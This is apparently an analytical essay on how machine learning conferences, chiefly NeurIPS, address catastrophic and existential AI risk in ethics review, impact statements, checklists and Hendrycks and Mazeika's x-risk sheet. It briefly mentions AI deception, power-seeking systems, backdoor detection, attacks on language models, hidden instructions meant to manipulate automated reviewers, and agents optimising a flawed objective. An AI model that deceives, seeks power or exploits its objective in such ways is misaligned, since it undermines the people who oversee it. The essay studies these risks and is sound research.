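Late in the process, the chairs searched the submissions for papers that reviewers should have flagged. They looked for datasets withdrawn by their creators and for work on surveillance or on generating faces and voices. They recommended that future chairs run systematic searches for common ethical issues. Such searches would work well for withdrawn datasets, which can be searched for by name, but would do little to find a rare danger that nobody had thought to list. Finding that danger would still depend on one alert reviewer.

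The retrospective's list of common issues includes one clear case of misuse at scale, text and image generators that could produce material for misinformation campaigns. Most of the other issues concern data, consent, documentation and surveillance. The list does not include weapons, pandemics or loss of control.

Liu and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers. In 21 reviews (21.9%), the issue was compliance with policy, usually missing paperwork. One reviewer wanted more details about the protocol for experiments on monkeys, and another asked whether an oversight board had approved research with human subjects. In 67 reviews (69.8%), the issue needed more judgement. Reviewers worried that a voice conversion tool could help white supremacists harass people, that image generators might spread racially biased standards of beauty, and that authors had used datasets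 with a troubled history. The reviewer of a paper on identifying chess players from their moves pointed out that marketers and the police might like to recognise people by their decisions. Others raised the environmental impact of large models. Liu and colleagues did not report catastrophic risk as a theme, though they may have left out a single remark about it.

Reviewers recommended adding material in 64 reviews and removing something in 6. In 49 they wanted the authors to identify or discuss an issue, and in 26 they wanted steps to reduce the harm. Whenever authors replied, they accepted at least part of the advice.

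These 96 reviews are only about a fifth of the total. NeurIPS published the reviews of accepted papers but let authors decide whether to release those of rejected papers, and the reviews of 215 rejected papers are not public. The public reviews were probably not typical. Authors replied to 56 of the 96 (58%) but to only 31% of all ethics reviews, so those in the public set were more willing to engage. The most serious objections may also be in the unpublished reviews, since papers with grave problems were less likely to be accepted. Nobody outside the process can check whether any of the unpublished reviews concerned a catastrophe.

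### Harms shared by a whole subfield

According to Liu and colleagues, authors commonly concede that a kind of technology can do harm but argue that publishing their paper makes matters no worse, because it is one example among many. This argument is especially important for the largest dangers. Braverman and colleagues, for example, developed a way to summarise large, incomplete datasets for clustering, which means sorting data into groups. They acknowledged that clustering has problems with fairness and privacy, but wrote that "our research is not expected to introduce new negative societal impact".

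Authors used the argument to defend their papers and to explain why they had proposed no remedy, since a single paper can't repair a whole field. Biggs and colleagues had defended their 2020 paper similarly. Liu and colleagues did not count how many of the 231 statements contained the argument.

In 14 of the 96 reviews (14.6%), ethics reviewers also treated an issue as part of a larger one in the subfield or the whole field. One reviewed a paper on conditional generative adversarial networks, which produce images of a requested type. Its authors had admitted that malicious people could misuse the method, but the reviewer thought that this "doesn't seem particularly unique" to the method and was not a reason to reject the paper. Another reviewer defended the use of two ethically doubtful image collections because they were well established, and wrote that the question of their use "should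 not be assigned to a single set of authors".

These reviewers were deciding whether to block a paper, while Braverman and colleagues were deciding what to write in one. A reviewer can accept the argument as a reason not to reject a paper and still think the harm is worth a paragraph, and some reviewers took this position. One reviewed a paper whose authors had admitted that their vision model needed a great deal of data. As the reviewer summarised it, their reply was "so is every other modeling approach", which the reviewer considered a first step but not an answer. Another thought that the privacy problems in a paper on diagnosing COVID-19 from chest X-rays came from the general technique of training a model across several hospitals, but still wanted the paper to discuss them because its data was about patients' health.

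According to both the TMLR and the 2023 NeurIPS guidelines, real-world impact often comes from the cumulative progress of many papers, which makes it hard to attribute to any one of them. This is one premise of the argument that authors may leave impact out, but that conclusion appears in neither set of guidelines, and authors are expected to discuss potential harms under both.

Whether or not the argument is sound, its effect depends on the kind of harm. Someone who accepts it for bias can still test their own model and report the result. For misuse, a single paper may supply the missing step, as Klicpera and colleagues evidently feared. An individual author has much less to report about long-term risk, because the danger comes from the progress of the whole field. Liu and colleagues urged authors to say whether a harm was specific to their paper or common to the subfield, and to begin with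 the specific ones. They suspected that authors left out shared harms for fear of repeating others or attracting undue blame. In a statement of about 110 words, an author who follows this order may run out of room before reaching the shared harms.

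## A 2022 proposal to ask researchers about existential risk directly

In a 2022 paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed asking individual authors about existential risk, or x-risk, that comes from the progress of a whole field. They wanted each author to report whether a paper makes AI systems safer or merely more capable. They begin by complaining that AI research "lacks a systematic discussion" of how to manage long-tail risks, including speculative ones. The appendix contains the "x-risk sheet", a form of fifteen questions with a template that researchers could paste into their own papers.

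The complaint was slightly too strong, because *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) had already made existential safety its explicit objective. But ARCHES supports the complaint about the wider literature, noting that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that Amodei co-wrote, and at least two other research agendas don't discuss existential risk directly.

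### The ideas behind the sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika took most of their vocabulary from safety engineering, including hazard (the source of danger), exposure to it, and vulnerability to its effects. Their risk equation multiplies these three factors and divides the result by the ability to cope. They also use the term "tail risk" for a risk with a low probability and very large consequences.

They used the equation to sort safety research. Work on robustness, which helps a system withstand attacks and unusual situations, reduces vulnerability. Monitoring reduces exposure by detecting hazards, and alignment makes the AI system itself less hazardous. Systemic safety, their term for work such as improving defences against cyberattacks, affects all three factors. A researcher can use this scheme to name the factor a method changes without predicting a particular disaster.

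The proposal also lists eight "speculative" hazards: weapons, misinformation, enfeeblement (people hand over so much to machines that they can no longer govern themselves), badly specified objectives, the permanent dominance of one group's values, abilities that emerge unexpectedly, deception by AI systems, and systems that seek power. Most of these do not clearly fit any of the seven kinds of harm in the ethics guidelines.

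Hendrycks and Mazeika thought it simplistic to require every safety paper to reduce a risk directly. Accidents in complex systems rarely have a single root cause, and contributing factors include competitive pressure, the cost of safety features and an organisation's safety culture. Researchers may therefore claim "diffuse" effects on such factors.

### The fifteen questions

Authors write answers to seven of the questions and tick a box for the other eight if the description fits. A tick generally counts against the work, although the instructions warn that no single answer decides whether a paper matters for existential risk. Questions 1 to 8 deal with long-term impact:

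1. **Overview.** How is the work meant to reduce existential risk? Authors should consider anticipating objections and explaining what would change their minds.
2. **Direct effects.** Which hazards, vulnerabilities or ways of failing does it affect? The suggestions range from weaponised AI to systems that spread backup copies of themselves.
3. **Diffuse effects.** Which contributing factors does it improve? Audits, whistleblowers and incident reports are among the examples.
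4. **What's at stake.** In what future scenario could the research prevent "sudden, large-scale loss of life"? If there is none, authors describe another great benefit.
5. **Result fragility.** Do the findings depend on strong theoretical assumptions, easy tests or delicate settings? Plausible ideas are abundant in deep learning, so an untested one is worth little.
6. **Problem difficulty.** Is it implausible that any system could do the task much better than people? If so, human-level AI would probably solve the problem anyway, and research on it now matters less.
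7. **Human unreliability.** Does the method depend on hand-built components or on people being reliable?
8. **Competitive pressures.** Does it cost much in capability or money? Companies may then refuse to use it unless regulations force them to.

Questions 9 to 14 concern the balance between safety and general capabilities, such as reasoning and accuracy on typical tasks. A model can score better on a safety test simply because it has improved overall. For example, more accurate models are more truthful but also more capable, which could help or harm safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika call such side effects on capabilities "capabilities externalities".

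Question 9 asks how the work improves safety more than it improves capabilities. Question 10, headed "Red Teaming", requires authors to argue against themselves by describing a way in which the work hastens general capabilities or existential risks. The next four are boxes to tick:

- The work advances tasks that capabilities researchers already study (question 11).
- It helps with general goals, from classification and planning to AI that improves itself (question 12).
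- General cognitive ability or education strongly predicts how well people do the task (question 13).
- Any gain in safety comes along with, or because of, a gain in capability (question 14).

Question 15 leaves room for clarifications and doubts.

The questions on capabilities would have changed at least one of the 2020 alignment statements. Stiennon and colleagues presented training on human preferences mainly as a way to align AI with its designers' wishes. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that training language models on users' preferences about tasks such as summarisation can amount to making the models more intelligent, because users prefer smarter ones. On the sheet, Stiennon and colleagues would probably have had to tick question 12, whose list includes generating text and following clear instructions. Their statement would then have presented the danger it described as something the paper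 might add to, as well as a reason for the work.

### A safety paper and an ordinary paper

One of the five completed sheets in the appendix is for adversarial training, a well-known method. An attacker can often fool an image classifier by changing a picture slightly, and adversarial training protects a neural network by training it on the worst such changes. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who did not write the adversarial training paper, completed the sheet from its authors' point of view.

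Their case for relevance to existential risk is indirect. If one AI system scores another's behaviour, a powerful system trying to maximise its score would act like an attacker and look for behaviour that the scorer wrongly approves of. If the scorer is hard to fool, the other system may have to do what people actually wanted to score well. They admit that the kind of small change used in the original experiments may be irrelevant to such systems, but expect that the general method could be adapted.

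*CUDA*, an ordinary capability paper by Ahn, Ko and Yun, is a useful comparison. It was a poster at a 2022 workshop, and its abstract is on the page for NeurIPS's *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety*. The method helps image classifiers learn from data with far fewer examples of some categories than others by choosing how strongly to alter each category's training images. The "long-tailed" in its full title refers to the rare categories, not to tail risk. The answers for CUDA below are invented.

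| Question | Adversarial training, as Hendrycks and Mazeika answered | CUDA, invented answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Overview | Makes objectives harder for powerful systems to exploit | No such aim |
| 2. Direct effects | Vulnerability, badly specified objectives | None |
| 3. Diffuse effects | Layered defences, cost of safety features, monitoring, safety culture | Perhaps fewer errors on rare cases |
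| 4. What's at stake | A system with power over human lives exploits its objective | Better recognition of rare diseases in scans |
| 5. Result fragility | No | Arguably yes, if the tests use only small datasets |
| 6. Problem difficulty | Yes | No |
| 7. Human unreliability | No | No |
| 8. Competitive pressures | Yes | No |
| 9. Safety over capabilities | Lowers ordinary accuracy and raises training costs | No good answer |
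| 10. Red teaming | Related research improved language models | Improves existing methods for uneven data |
| 11. General tasks | No | Yes, image recognition |
| 12. General goals | No | Yes, classification |
| 13. General aptitude | No | Probably not |
| 14. Safety via capabilities | No | Yes, if its authors claim a safety benefit |
| 15. Other | Cheaper versions may become worth using | Relevance to existential risk is doubtful |

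Adversarial training lowers accuracy, which helps it on question 9, because the method does not make models more capable, but hurts it on question 8, because companies do not want less accurate models. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge that, for such reasons, most image classifiers in real use were not trained this way. A method would do best on both questions if it improved safety, left general capabilities unchanged and cost almost nothing.

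CUDA might have answered NeurIPS's 2021 question about negative societal impacts by mentioning surveillance or by stating that no harm was expected. Neither answer would reveal that the paper makes AI slightly more capable. On the sheet, the researchers would have to tick at least two boxes saying so, and could not use the excuse that other papers do the same. But surveillance would probably not appear, because the sheet has no question about ordinary harms. Misuse would come up mainly under question 10, and only if the researchers connected it with existential risk. The sheet would therefore have been a poor replacement for the NeurIPS question but a reasonable supplement to it.

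### Who used the sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika completed all five sheets in the appendix themselves. Two were for papers they had helped to write, one on detecting anomalies and one on text adventure games that test whether an agent behaves morally. The other three were for other people's work, including a proof by Turner and colleagues that optimal agents tend to seek power. The examples show how they meant the form to work, but not how other people would interpret it.

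At least two later papers included a completed sheet. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), published at NeurIPS, tested how well models can predict events such as missile launches. *HarmBench* (2024), published at ICML, provides tests of automated attacks on language models and of how reliably the models refuse harmful requests. Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote both, so neither paper is evidence that the sheet had spread beyond them and their collaborators. Others may have used it too, since nobody appears to have counted its users and a form in an appendix is easy to miss, but there is no sign that it became common practice.

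*HarmBench* says in its sheet's answer on red teaming that better tools for finding failures could make AI systems more reliable, which would give companies stronger reasons to let them act more autonomously. Safety research might add to long-term risk in this way, and the 2020 rule had given authors little reason to look for it. Other sheets contain similar admissions. Tools that find hidden malicious behaviour in neural networks might lead armed forces to trust AI more, and better anomaly detection might help totalitarian governments. On the sheet for the proof about power, the answer to the same question is "N/A".

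Hendrycks and four other researchers also organised the virtual NeurIPS workshop on 9 December 2022 where CUDA was presented as a poster. The organisers believed it was the first workshop at a leading machine learning conference to discuss existential risk explicitly. The ML Safety Newsletter announced $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for papers that discussed their relation to "the reduction of catastrophic or existential risks from AI".

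In 2020 authors had nothing to gain in review by writing about such dangers, and now there was $50,000 for doing so. But the prize was for explaining how a paper reduced the risk, so it gave authors no obvious reason to admit that their own work might increase it. The announcement didn't require the sheet, and the papers in the programme varied in how closely they related to such dangers. One poster was about regularising an agent's side effects, the subject of Turner and colleagues' 2020 paper, while the CUDA abstract mentioned no danger.

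### Objections

One critic thought the sheet invited authors to invent stories, because for most AI papers someone could find an abstract scenario in which the work reduced existential risk, whether or not it did. The critic compared the sheet to the safety questionnaires psychology students complete just before a deadline so they can go ahead with a study. If many researchers had to use it, people with nothing to say about safety would feel pressure to claim that their work helped, a habit critics call safetywashing.

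The critic's example was *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*. According to its sheet, the research could improve decisions, better decisions would lower the risk of conflict, and less conflict would slow the development of AI weapons. Each step is plausible, but the sheet does not require an estimate of how likely each one is or how large the effect would be. The critic had spent about two years building a forecasting platform and stopped because the work did not seem to matter for alignment.

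Someone who worked for Hendrycks replied, adding that Hendrycks had not reviewed the answer. They conceded that researchers could exploit a questionnaire, but said vague talk and social influence were easier to exploit. Without the sheet, the forecasting paper would still have appeared, and the researchers could have told funders it was relevant to safety without writing down anything others could attack. A fixed form also makes it harder to tell different audiences different stories. This is a good defence of the sheet as a record of claims, but it depends on readers challenging those claims, and reviewers at a large conference have little time for that.

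The question about large-scale loss of life is the most open to speculation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that scenarios are useful if their assumptions are explicit, but that nobody should present them as established forecasts. It recommends separate questions about what starts a failure, how it spreads, what would limit it and why recovery would be impossible. The x-risk sheet combines these, and its fourth question does not cover recovery, so an author could answer it fully by describing a catastrophe that humanity would survive.

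Claims about diffuse effects are also hard to check. Four of the five sheets in the appendix list safety culture as a factor that a paper might improve. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) cautions that the elements of a safety culture are "not deployable artifacts with predictable risk-reduction effects". Hendrycks and Mazeika would answer that demanding a direct link leaves out many real causes of accidents. That is true, but accepting indirect links also makes weak claims hard to refute.

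The sheet suits safety papers better than others. Hendrycks and Mazeika designed it to help researchers analyse "their safety research papers", and all five of their examples are safety papers. A researcher filling it in for an ordinary paper would answer "none" to much of the first part and learn mainly that the work adds to general capabilities, which most machine learning researchers consider a success. Hendrycks's employee had little worry about requiring the sheet for papers that claimed to be about AI safety or sought safety funding, but some worry about requiring it at every conference.

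Another weakness is that authors assess their own work. All five example sheets are favourable, which is unsurprising, since Hendrycks and Mazeika chose papers they thought reduced the risk. The red-teaming question is a partial safeguard, but authors can answer it and then explain why the danger is small, as in the sheet on detecting hidden malicious behaviour. That sheet says armed forces might use AI more, but that the research lowers existential risk overall.

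The paper's main text proposes a stricter test, in which researchers measure how much a method improves both a safety score and general measures such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of images. Hendrycks and Mazeika showed that anomaly detection and accuracy usually improve together, but that some methods improve detection with little gain in accuracy. Other researchers could check such figures, but the sheet does not require any.

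Even with figures, people may disagree about what counts as safety. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), experts considered a related proposal about how much companies invest in safety compared with capabilities. Common concerns were that safety and capabilities are hard to define and that companies could game the distinction. Academic authors have less money at stake than companies, but they also want their work to count as safety research when a prize or grant depends on it.

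## The code of ethics and the checklist from 2022 to 2026

The papers that Liu and colleagues studied came from the checklist's first year. NeurIPS has since reworded the checklist's question about harm and added one asking whether the work conforms to a Code of Ethics. Authors in 2026 have more rules to follow than authors in 2020 or 2021 did, including detailed ones on data, consent and the release of models, but they can follow all of them without mentioning catastrophic risks.

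### From guidelines to a code

In its 2022 checklist, NeurIPS (2022) asked authors whether they had discussed "any potential negative societal impacts" of their work, as it had in 2021. Its examples were malicious or unintended use (disinformation, fake profiles and surveillance), environmental impact, unfairness, privacy and security. NeurIPS expected many papers to be foundational, with no particular application, but warned that "being foundational does not imply that research has no societal impacts". Authors who saw a direct path to a harmful application were supposed to point it out, even if it was not specific to their paper.

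The last clause was a response to an excuse that Liu and colleagues often found in the 2021 papers, that one more paper on a familiar technique adds no new harm. Someone who improved a clustering method still had to mention the privacy problems of clustering in general if there was a direct path to them.

Soon afterwards NeurIPS adopted its Code of Ethics. *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*, by Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, describes it as the result of a multi-year effort and as "an initial version that will evolve over time". There was considerable continuity with the 2021 guidelines, since Raji had worked on them, as had Kate Crawford and Alina Beygelzimer, both among the people the three chairs thanked.

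Bengio and colleagues argued that researchers can often minimise harm through "practical improvements to research practice", such as better documentation and more careful release of models. This argument is convincing for many harms. For example, a researcher who records where a dataset came from makes it easier for others to find its biases. The argument is much weaker for a danger that comes from the progress of the whole field, because well-documented research presumably speeds up that progress at least as much as badly documented research does.

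### What the code covers

Part of the code covers the research process. It requires authors to pay research workers at least the local minimum wage, follow their institution's rules on human subjects, ask for consent when they collect data about real people, and stop using datasets that their creators have withdrawn. These duties extend the work of the ethics boards and have fairly clear criteria for compliance.

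The part on consequences is looser and lists eight areas "of particular concern". The table gives the main duty in each area and the phrase that comes closest to describing a very large harm.

| Area | What authors should do | Closest phrase to a very large harm |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Consider foreseeable ways their technology could hurt people | "harm, injure or kill people" |
| Security | Consider security holes and accidents, and act against them | "serious accidents" |
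| Discrimination | Consider exclusion from services such as healthcare or credit | None |
| Surveillance | Check local law before collecting bulk surveillance data | "endanger individual well-being" |
| Deception and harassment | Communicate whether their approach could help with fraud, impersonation or abuse | "influence political processes" |
| Environment | Consider effects such as emissions and fossil fuel extraction | "substantial amounts of greenhouse gasses" |
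| Human rights | Avoid work that facilitates illegal activity | "deny people rights" |
| Bias and fairness | Inspect models and datasets for suspected bias | None |

The list does not name mass-casualty misuse or loss of control, and it does not mention pandemics or biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Its safety entry covers harm through "direct application, side effects, or potential misuse". This is broad enough to include a technology that could kill a million people, but the entry does not distinguish it from one that could kill a single patient. An author could fit loss of control under side effects, though the entry is about what a technology "can be used to" do, which suggests a person using it. The harm must also be "foreseeable", a higher bar than the 2020 call's "potential".

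Under the code, NeurIPS does not accept research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems". This rule covers almost no large-scale misuse, because dangerous methods usually have some other primary goal. The similar wording on the 2020 review form had the same gap.

The entry on human rights looks stricter because it prohibits circulating research that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". Making a biological weapon is illegal almost everywhere, so a reviewer could cite this rule to object to a paper that made it easier to build one. But a reviewer who read "facilitates" that broadly would also have to object to language models that can write phishing emails and to much of computer security, and NeurIPS does not apply the rule that way.

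The code's links to further reading come closer to the catastrophic cases than the code itself does. Under safety, NeurIPS links to an overview of key concepts in AI safety. Under the "dual use problem", meaning technology that serves both peaceful and harmful ends, it links to a paper on AI-powered drug discovery, which appears to be the work on chemical weapons that Hendrycks and Mazeika cited.

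Under the code, authors should release models with a high risk of misuse "with necessary safeguards", for example by making users agree to a code of conduct. Such an agreement might restrain a careless company, but it would not stop a terrorist, who would sign it anyway. Another entry encourages authors to make a system's code, weights and settings available so that outsiders can examine it. The code does not rank these two aims, which are compatible for most models but conflict for a model that could help someone design a pathogen, because publishing its weights would defeat the safeguards.

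### The three questions in 2026

By 2026 the checklist had sixteen questions. In its author guidelines, NeurIPS warns that it will reject papers that lack the checklist without reviewing them. Authors answer yes, no or N/A, and can add a justification of a sentence or two. The answers don't count towards the page limit, and NeurIPS publishes them with the paper.

Questions 9 to 11 deal with ethics and harm. The wording in the guidelines differs from that in the template authors fill in. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026), like other papers this year, reproduces the template at the end.

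| Question | Guidelines for authors | Template in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Code of Ethics | Whether authors have read the code "and ensured that your research conforms to it" | Whether the research conforms to the code "in every respect" |
| 10. Broader impacts | "did you discuss potential negative societal impacts of your work?" | Whether the paper discusses "both potential positive societal impacts and negative societal impacts of the work performed" |
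| 11. Safeguards | "safeguards in place for responsible release of models with a high risk for misuse" | "safeguards that have been put in place for responsible release of data or models" with a high risk of misuse |

Question 10 in the template again covers positive effects, which the chairs had dropped in 2021. The version in the guidelines begins with the condition "If appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper", which the template omits. In the guidelines, N/A means that the question does not apply or that the information is not available, but in the template an N/A to question 10 means "that there is no societal impact of the work performed".

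Question 11 is the closest the checklist comes to asking about misuse at scale. Its examples of risky releases are pretrained language models, image generators and datasets scraped from the internet, and its suggested safeguards are usage guidelines, restricted access and safety filters. NeurIPS concedes that effective safeguards are difficult and asks only for a good-faith effort. The question covers only what authors release, so "N/A" would be a truthful answer for a paper that described a dangerous method in full but released no model or dataset.

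Under the guidelines, answering "no" or "n/a" to a checklist question is generally not grounds for rejection, and reviewers are to treat the answers as one factor among several. In its main track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) also reminds authors that they do not need a section titled "broader impacts". They should still "consider" potential negative impacts and may discuss them anywhere in the paper or its supplement, but discussion in the main text counts toward the nine-page limit.

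The handbook reprints the Code of Ethics with some additions. The most important is a list of penalties, which include revoking a paper's publication and informing the authors' institutions. NeurIPS also reserves the right to investigate after the conference. The entry on surveillance now lists gender, race and sexuality among the characteristics that nobody should use surveillance data to predict, and the code has one more link on the climate. None of the changes concerns weapons, pandemics or control over AI systems. The new penalties don't affect authors who leave out these dangers, because the code asks authors only to consider most kinds of harm, and nobody can show that an author failed to do so.

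NeurIPS has responded to more capable AI in other parts of its rules. The handbook warns authors about invented citations, forbids hidden instructions meant to manipulate automated reviewing, and bars AI agents from authorship. The last checklist question is whether the paper describes any important use of large language models in its methods. These rules protect the integrity of papers and reviews, which is a conference's most immediate problem, but have little to do with what the systems in the papers might do outside the conference.

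### Harms with a "direct path"

The guidance on question 10 matters most for long-term risk. NeurIPS expects many papers to be foundational and not tied to applications, but authors who see "a direct path to any negative applications" should point it out. For example, authors who improve the quality of generative models might mention that people could use them to make deepfakes for disinformation. However, authors who propose a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks "do not need to mention" that it could let people train deepfake models faster.

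The exemption is sensible for deepfakes. If every optimisation paper included the same sentence about fake videos, readers would learn nothing from it and authors would paste it in. But the same reasoning means that authors almost never have to discuss more capable future systems, because progress towards them comes largely from generic improvements. If a hundred papers each make training 1% faster and the gains multiply, training becomes about 2.7 times faster (1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7), which could make a noticeable difference to what developers can build. None of the hundred papers has a direct path to any harm, so their authors have no duty to mention one.

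The guidance applies more readily to large-scale misuse. If a paper presents a model that proposes toxic molecules, the path to a chemical weapon is direct enough for the guidance to apply. Better text generation has a direct path to propaganda, as better image generation does to deepfakes. The guidance comes nowhere near requiring a paper to say that techniques like its own may one day contribute to systems that people can no longer control, though no rule forbids saying so.

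The 2022 version was somewhat more demanding. It was also limited to direct paths, but it included a warning that foundational research can have societal impacts and an instruction to mention harms that were not specific to the paper. The 2026 guidance has neither, and its examples of harm no longer include the environmental impact of training huge models. NeurIPS may have made these cuts just to shorten the text, and authors can still write about shared harms. But the cuts weaken the case against the argument that a paper is only one example among many.

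ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for language processing conferences, encourages authors to discuss potential risks "if they see a path" to positive or negative applications. Unlike the NeurIPS guidance, it doesn't specify a "direct" path, so a long and uncertain one would qualify. This gives authors worried about future systems slightly more reason to raise those worries, though "encourage" is weaker than NeurIPS's "should".

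NeurIPS also asks authors to consider harm in three situations: the technology works as intended, it is used as intended but gives wrong results, or someone misuses it. Loss of control could belong to either of the first two, because a system that competently pursues a badly chosen objective does what its designers specified but not what they wanted. The examples of possible remedies include "mechanisms to monitor how a system learns from feedback over time", which someone worried about loss of control would welcome, and "improving the efficiency and accessibility of ML". Hendrycks and Mazeika would be more likely to see greater efficiency as a drawback, since they ask authors, in their sheet, to admit when their work speeds up general capabilities.

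### Four answers from 2026

Four preprints in this year's NeurIPS template illustrate how authors deal with question 10, but they are not a representative sample. Some may never have been submitted to NeurIPS, and their answers do not show how reviewers reacted.

| Paper | Subject | Answer | Reason or danger given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenstein and Hallak | Optimisation theory | N/A | No direct route to deployment |
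| Yang and colleagues | Learning theory | N/A | No known direct path to a specific impact |
| Zhang and colleagues | Reasoning in language models | Yes | False assurance; misuse by an "indirect" path |
| Li and colleagues | Autonomous machine learning engineering | No | Lists five risks that the paper does not discuss |

Greenstein and Hallak (2026), in *Achieving Directional-Stationarity from a Single Random Direction Step*, address a common problem in optimisation, where a method gets stuck at a point from which a small move in the right direction would still improve the result. Their remedy works with any existing method. In each round, the computer also tries one step in a random direction and keeps it only if the result improves by enough. They prove that the points where the combined procedure settles almost surely have no improving direction left. The experiments ran on a laptop in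 minutes.

The work is very nearly the generic algorithm in the NeurIPS example, so answering N/A follows the guidance closely. Greenstein and Hallak describe it as foundational theory "without a direct deployment pathway". They candidly treat the question as a matter of compliance, adding that a discussion of broader impact could follow in a revised version "if required by venue policy".

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, propose a way to estimate from the training process alone how well a neural network will do on data it has not seen. Across 639 networks trained on two standard image datasets, their measure had a correlation of 0.9 or more with the actual gap between training and test performance. They too answer N/A, and they use the guidance's vocabulary to explain that they are "not aware of a direct path" from their measure to a specific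 impact "beyond the generic effects of progress in learning theory". The template defines N/A as meaning that the work has no societal impact at all, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge generic effects and set them aside. Those effects include long-term risk, if it is real.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, study what limits a language model's ability to reason through long searches. They trained 54 small models on Countdown, a puzzle that requires searching through many combinations. Models that tracked the relative positions of words did better than models that tracked absolute positions in 25 of 27 matched pairs. Adding layers helped with deep searches in a way that widening them did not. Results like these could help developers build models that reason better.

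They answer yes and describe two dangers in the justification. The first is that people might cite the paper's mathematical bounds to certify a design as reliable for "consequential reasoning" instead of testing it on the task in question. This specific and useful warning resembles Turner and colleagues' advice in 2020 not to trust a well-tested penalty blindly. The second is that people could misuse more capable reasoning models, "as with other capability gains". Because the paper studies a puzzle and releases only research code, they conclude that "any path to such misuse is indirect".

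The guidance requires authors to mention only direct paths, so Zhang and colleagues could have left out the second danger, but authors sometimes volunteer more than the rules ask. Zhang and colleagues' answer is very general. They don't identify who might misuse the models, for what, or on what scale, and they leave out anything a capable model might do without a malicious user, so a careful reader could not classify the answer as catastrophic risk. It is similar to the 2020 caveat by Zhou, Kuang and colleagues that any reinforcement learning method might have military uses.

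Of the four papers, the one by Li and colleagues at Meta is the closest to concerns about future systems, because its software agents automate part of AI research. The agents improve the model that ranks search suggestions on a platform with over a billion requests a day. An agent proposes a change, writes the code, launches the training, reads the results and decides whether to keep the change. Over 31 days, the agents tested 1,097 changes and kept 325. In a live test, the final model increased the number of searches by 0.23%. Engineers set the objective, occasionally steered the agents' search and reviewed the final model, but the agents did not wait for approval between experiments.

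The paper's broader impact section is mostly about how engineers move from running experiments to directing research. It describes a "flywheel" in which better agents produce more successes and those successes produce better agents, although returns diminish within a single campaign. It recommends live tests of agents' claimed results, permanent logs and clear human responsibility.

Li and colleagues answer no to question 10 because the section contains no equally concrete discussion of risks. The missing risks they list are objectives that reward the wrong thing, changes that fit the test data too closely, unsafe changes to models, greater use of computing power and unequal effects on users. None of these is catastrophic as stated. Two could become the concerns of the 2020 alignment papers if the agents worked on a much more powerful system, but Li and colleagues do not suggest this, and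 their agents only adjust a ranking model.

The paper has its own small examples of the first risk. An earlier version of the agents optimised a measure that gave too much weight to trivially predictable clicks, and some of its apparent gains did not carry over to real users. The later version had a better objective, but the final model made the page slower to appear. Li and colleagues note that an agent which optimises only quality will not reveal such a trade-off by itself. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts this pattern, though the harm here was only a delay.

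Their "no" is in some ways the most informative of the four answers, because it shows what they thought was missing, which an N/A does not. Ranking the papers by their share of yes answers would put this one below a paper that justified its yes with one vague sentence.

Four papers cannot show how common such answers are. Even if none of four randomly chosen papers mentioned catastrophe, the share of all papers that do could still be about half, by the same calculation as for the 2020 statements.

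### A ready-made sentence

Unlike NeurIPS, the machine learning conference ICML kept a written impact statement. But it also offers a standard sentence for authors with nothing in particular to report, which says that the work aims to advance machine learning and has many potential societal consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". This is more accurate than an N/A at NeurIPS, because authors who use it acknowledge that consequences exist. It takes even less thought, since they don't have to give a reason. Readers can't tell from this sentence whether a paper's authors worry about human extinction or have never considered it.

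Researchers who reviewed the ethics statements in AI music papers in 2025 criticised the NeurIPS checklist for encouraging bureaucracy. Music is a small field, and its authors would be unlikely to write about mass casualties under any rules, but Greenstein and Hallak's offer to add a discussion if the venue requires one illustrates the criticism. It also fits the decision to make N/A the natural answer for foundational work. Thousands of people must complete the checklist just before a deadline, so they will tend to give the shortest acceptable answer.

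### Less public evidence

No content analysis of NeurIPS papers after 2021 seems to match the scale of the study by Liu and colleagues. Such a study would be easier now in one respect, because every paper with a checklist answers a numbered question about broader impacts, usually with a justification. A program could extract the answers to question 10 from all 5,290 papers that the main track accepted in 2025.

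A simple word search would be misleading, though, because all four preprints kept the template's guidance, which mentions disinformation, surveillance, deepfakes and misuse. A search for "disinformation" would match almost every paper that kept the guidance, including those on pure mathematics, unless the template text was removed first. The guidance does not contain "catastrophic", "extinction" or "pandemic", so searches for those words would have only the older problem that they also have technical meanings.

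Evidence from the ethics reviews has become harder to get. In 2021 Liu and colleagues could read all the ethics reviews of accepted papers. NeurIPS still publishes the ordinary reviews of accepted papers, but according to *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Ethics Reviewers* (Hyland and Moss, 2026), authors now decide whether to make their ethics review public, and NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged submissions during the process. Hyland and Moss, who chair the ethics review, present these steps as a way to reduce the risk of exposure. That is a reasonable aim, since a public flag could damage a student's reputation over a misunderstanding. But researchers will see only the reviews that authors are happy to show, which are probably the milder ones.

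A reviewer who sees a catastrophic danger in a paper can raise it through ethics review. Under the handbook, reviewers and area chairs flag "potential violations" of the Code of Ethics, and ethics reviewers then write comments that the authors can answer. The ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but the programme chairs can in extreme cases, "regardless of scientific quality or contribution", the phrase they had used in 2020. A paper on making AI agents more autonomous breaks no rule in the code, however, so a reviewer who thought it dangerous would have to stretch the entry on safety to flag it.

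### Where catastrophic misuse is assessed

Companies that build the most capable models write about catastrophic misuse, but mostly outside conference papers. With a new model, they publish a system card that describes how they tested it and what safeguards they added. Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards cover, among other things, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. The agents in Li and colleagues' paper ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. NeurIPS authors can use such a model in every experiment without having to mention those findings.

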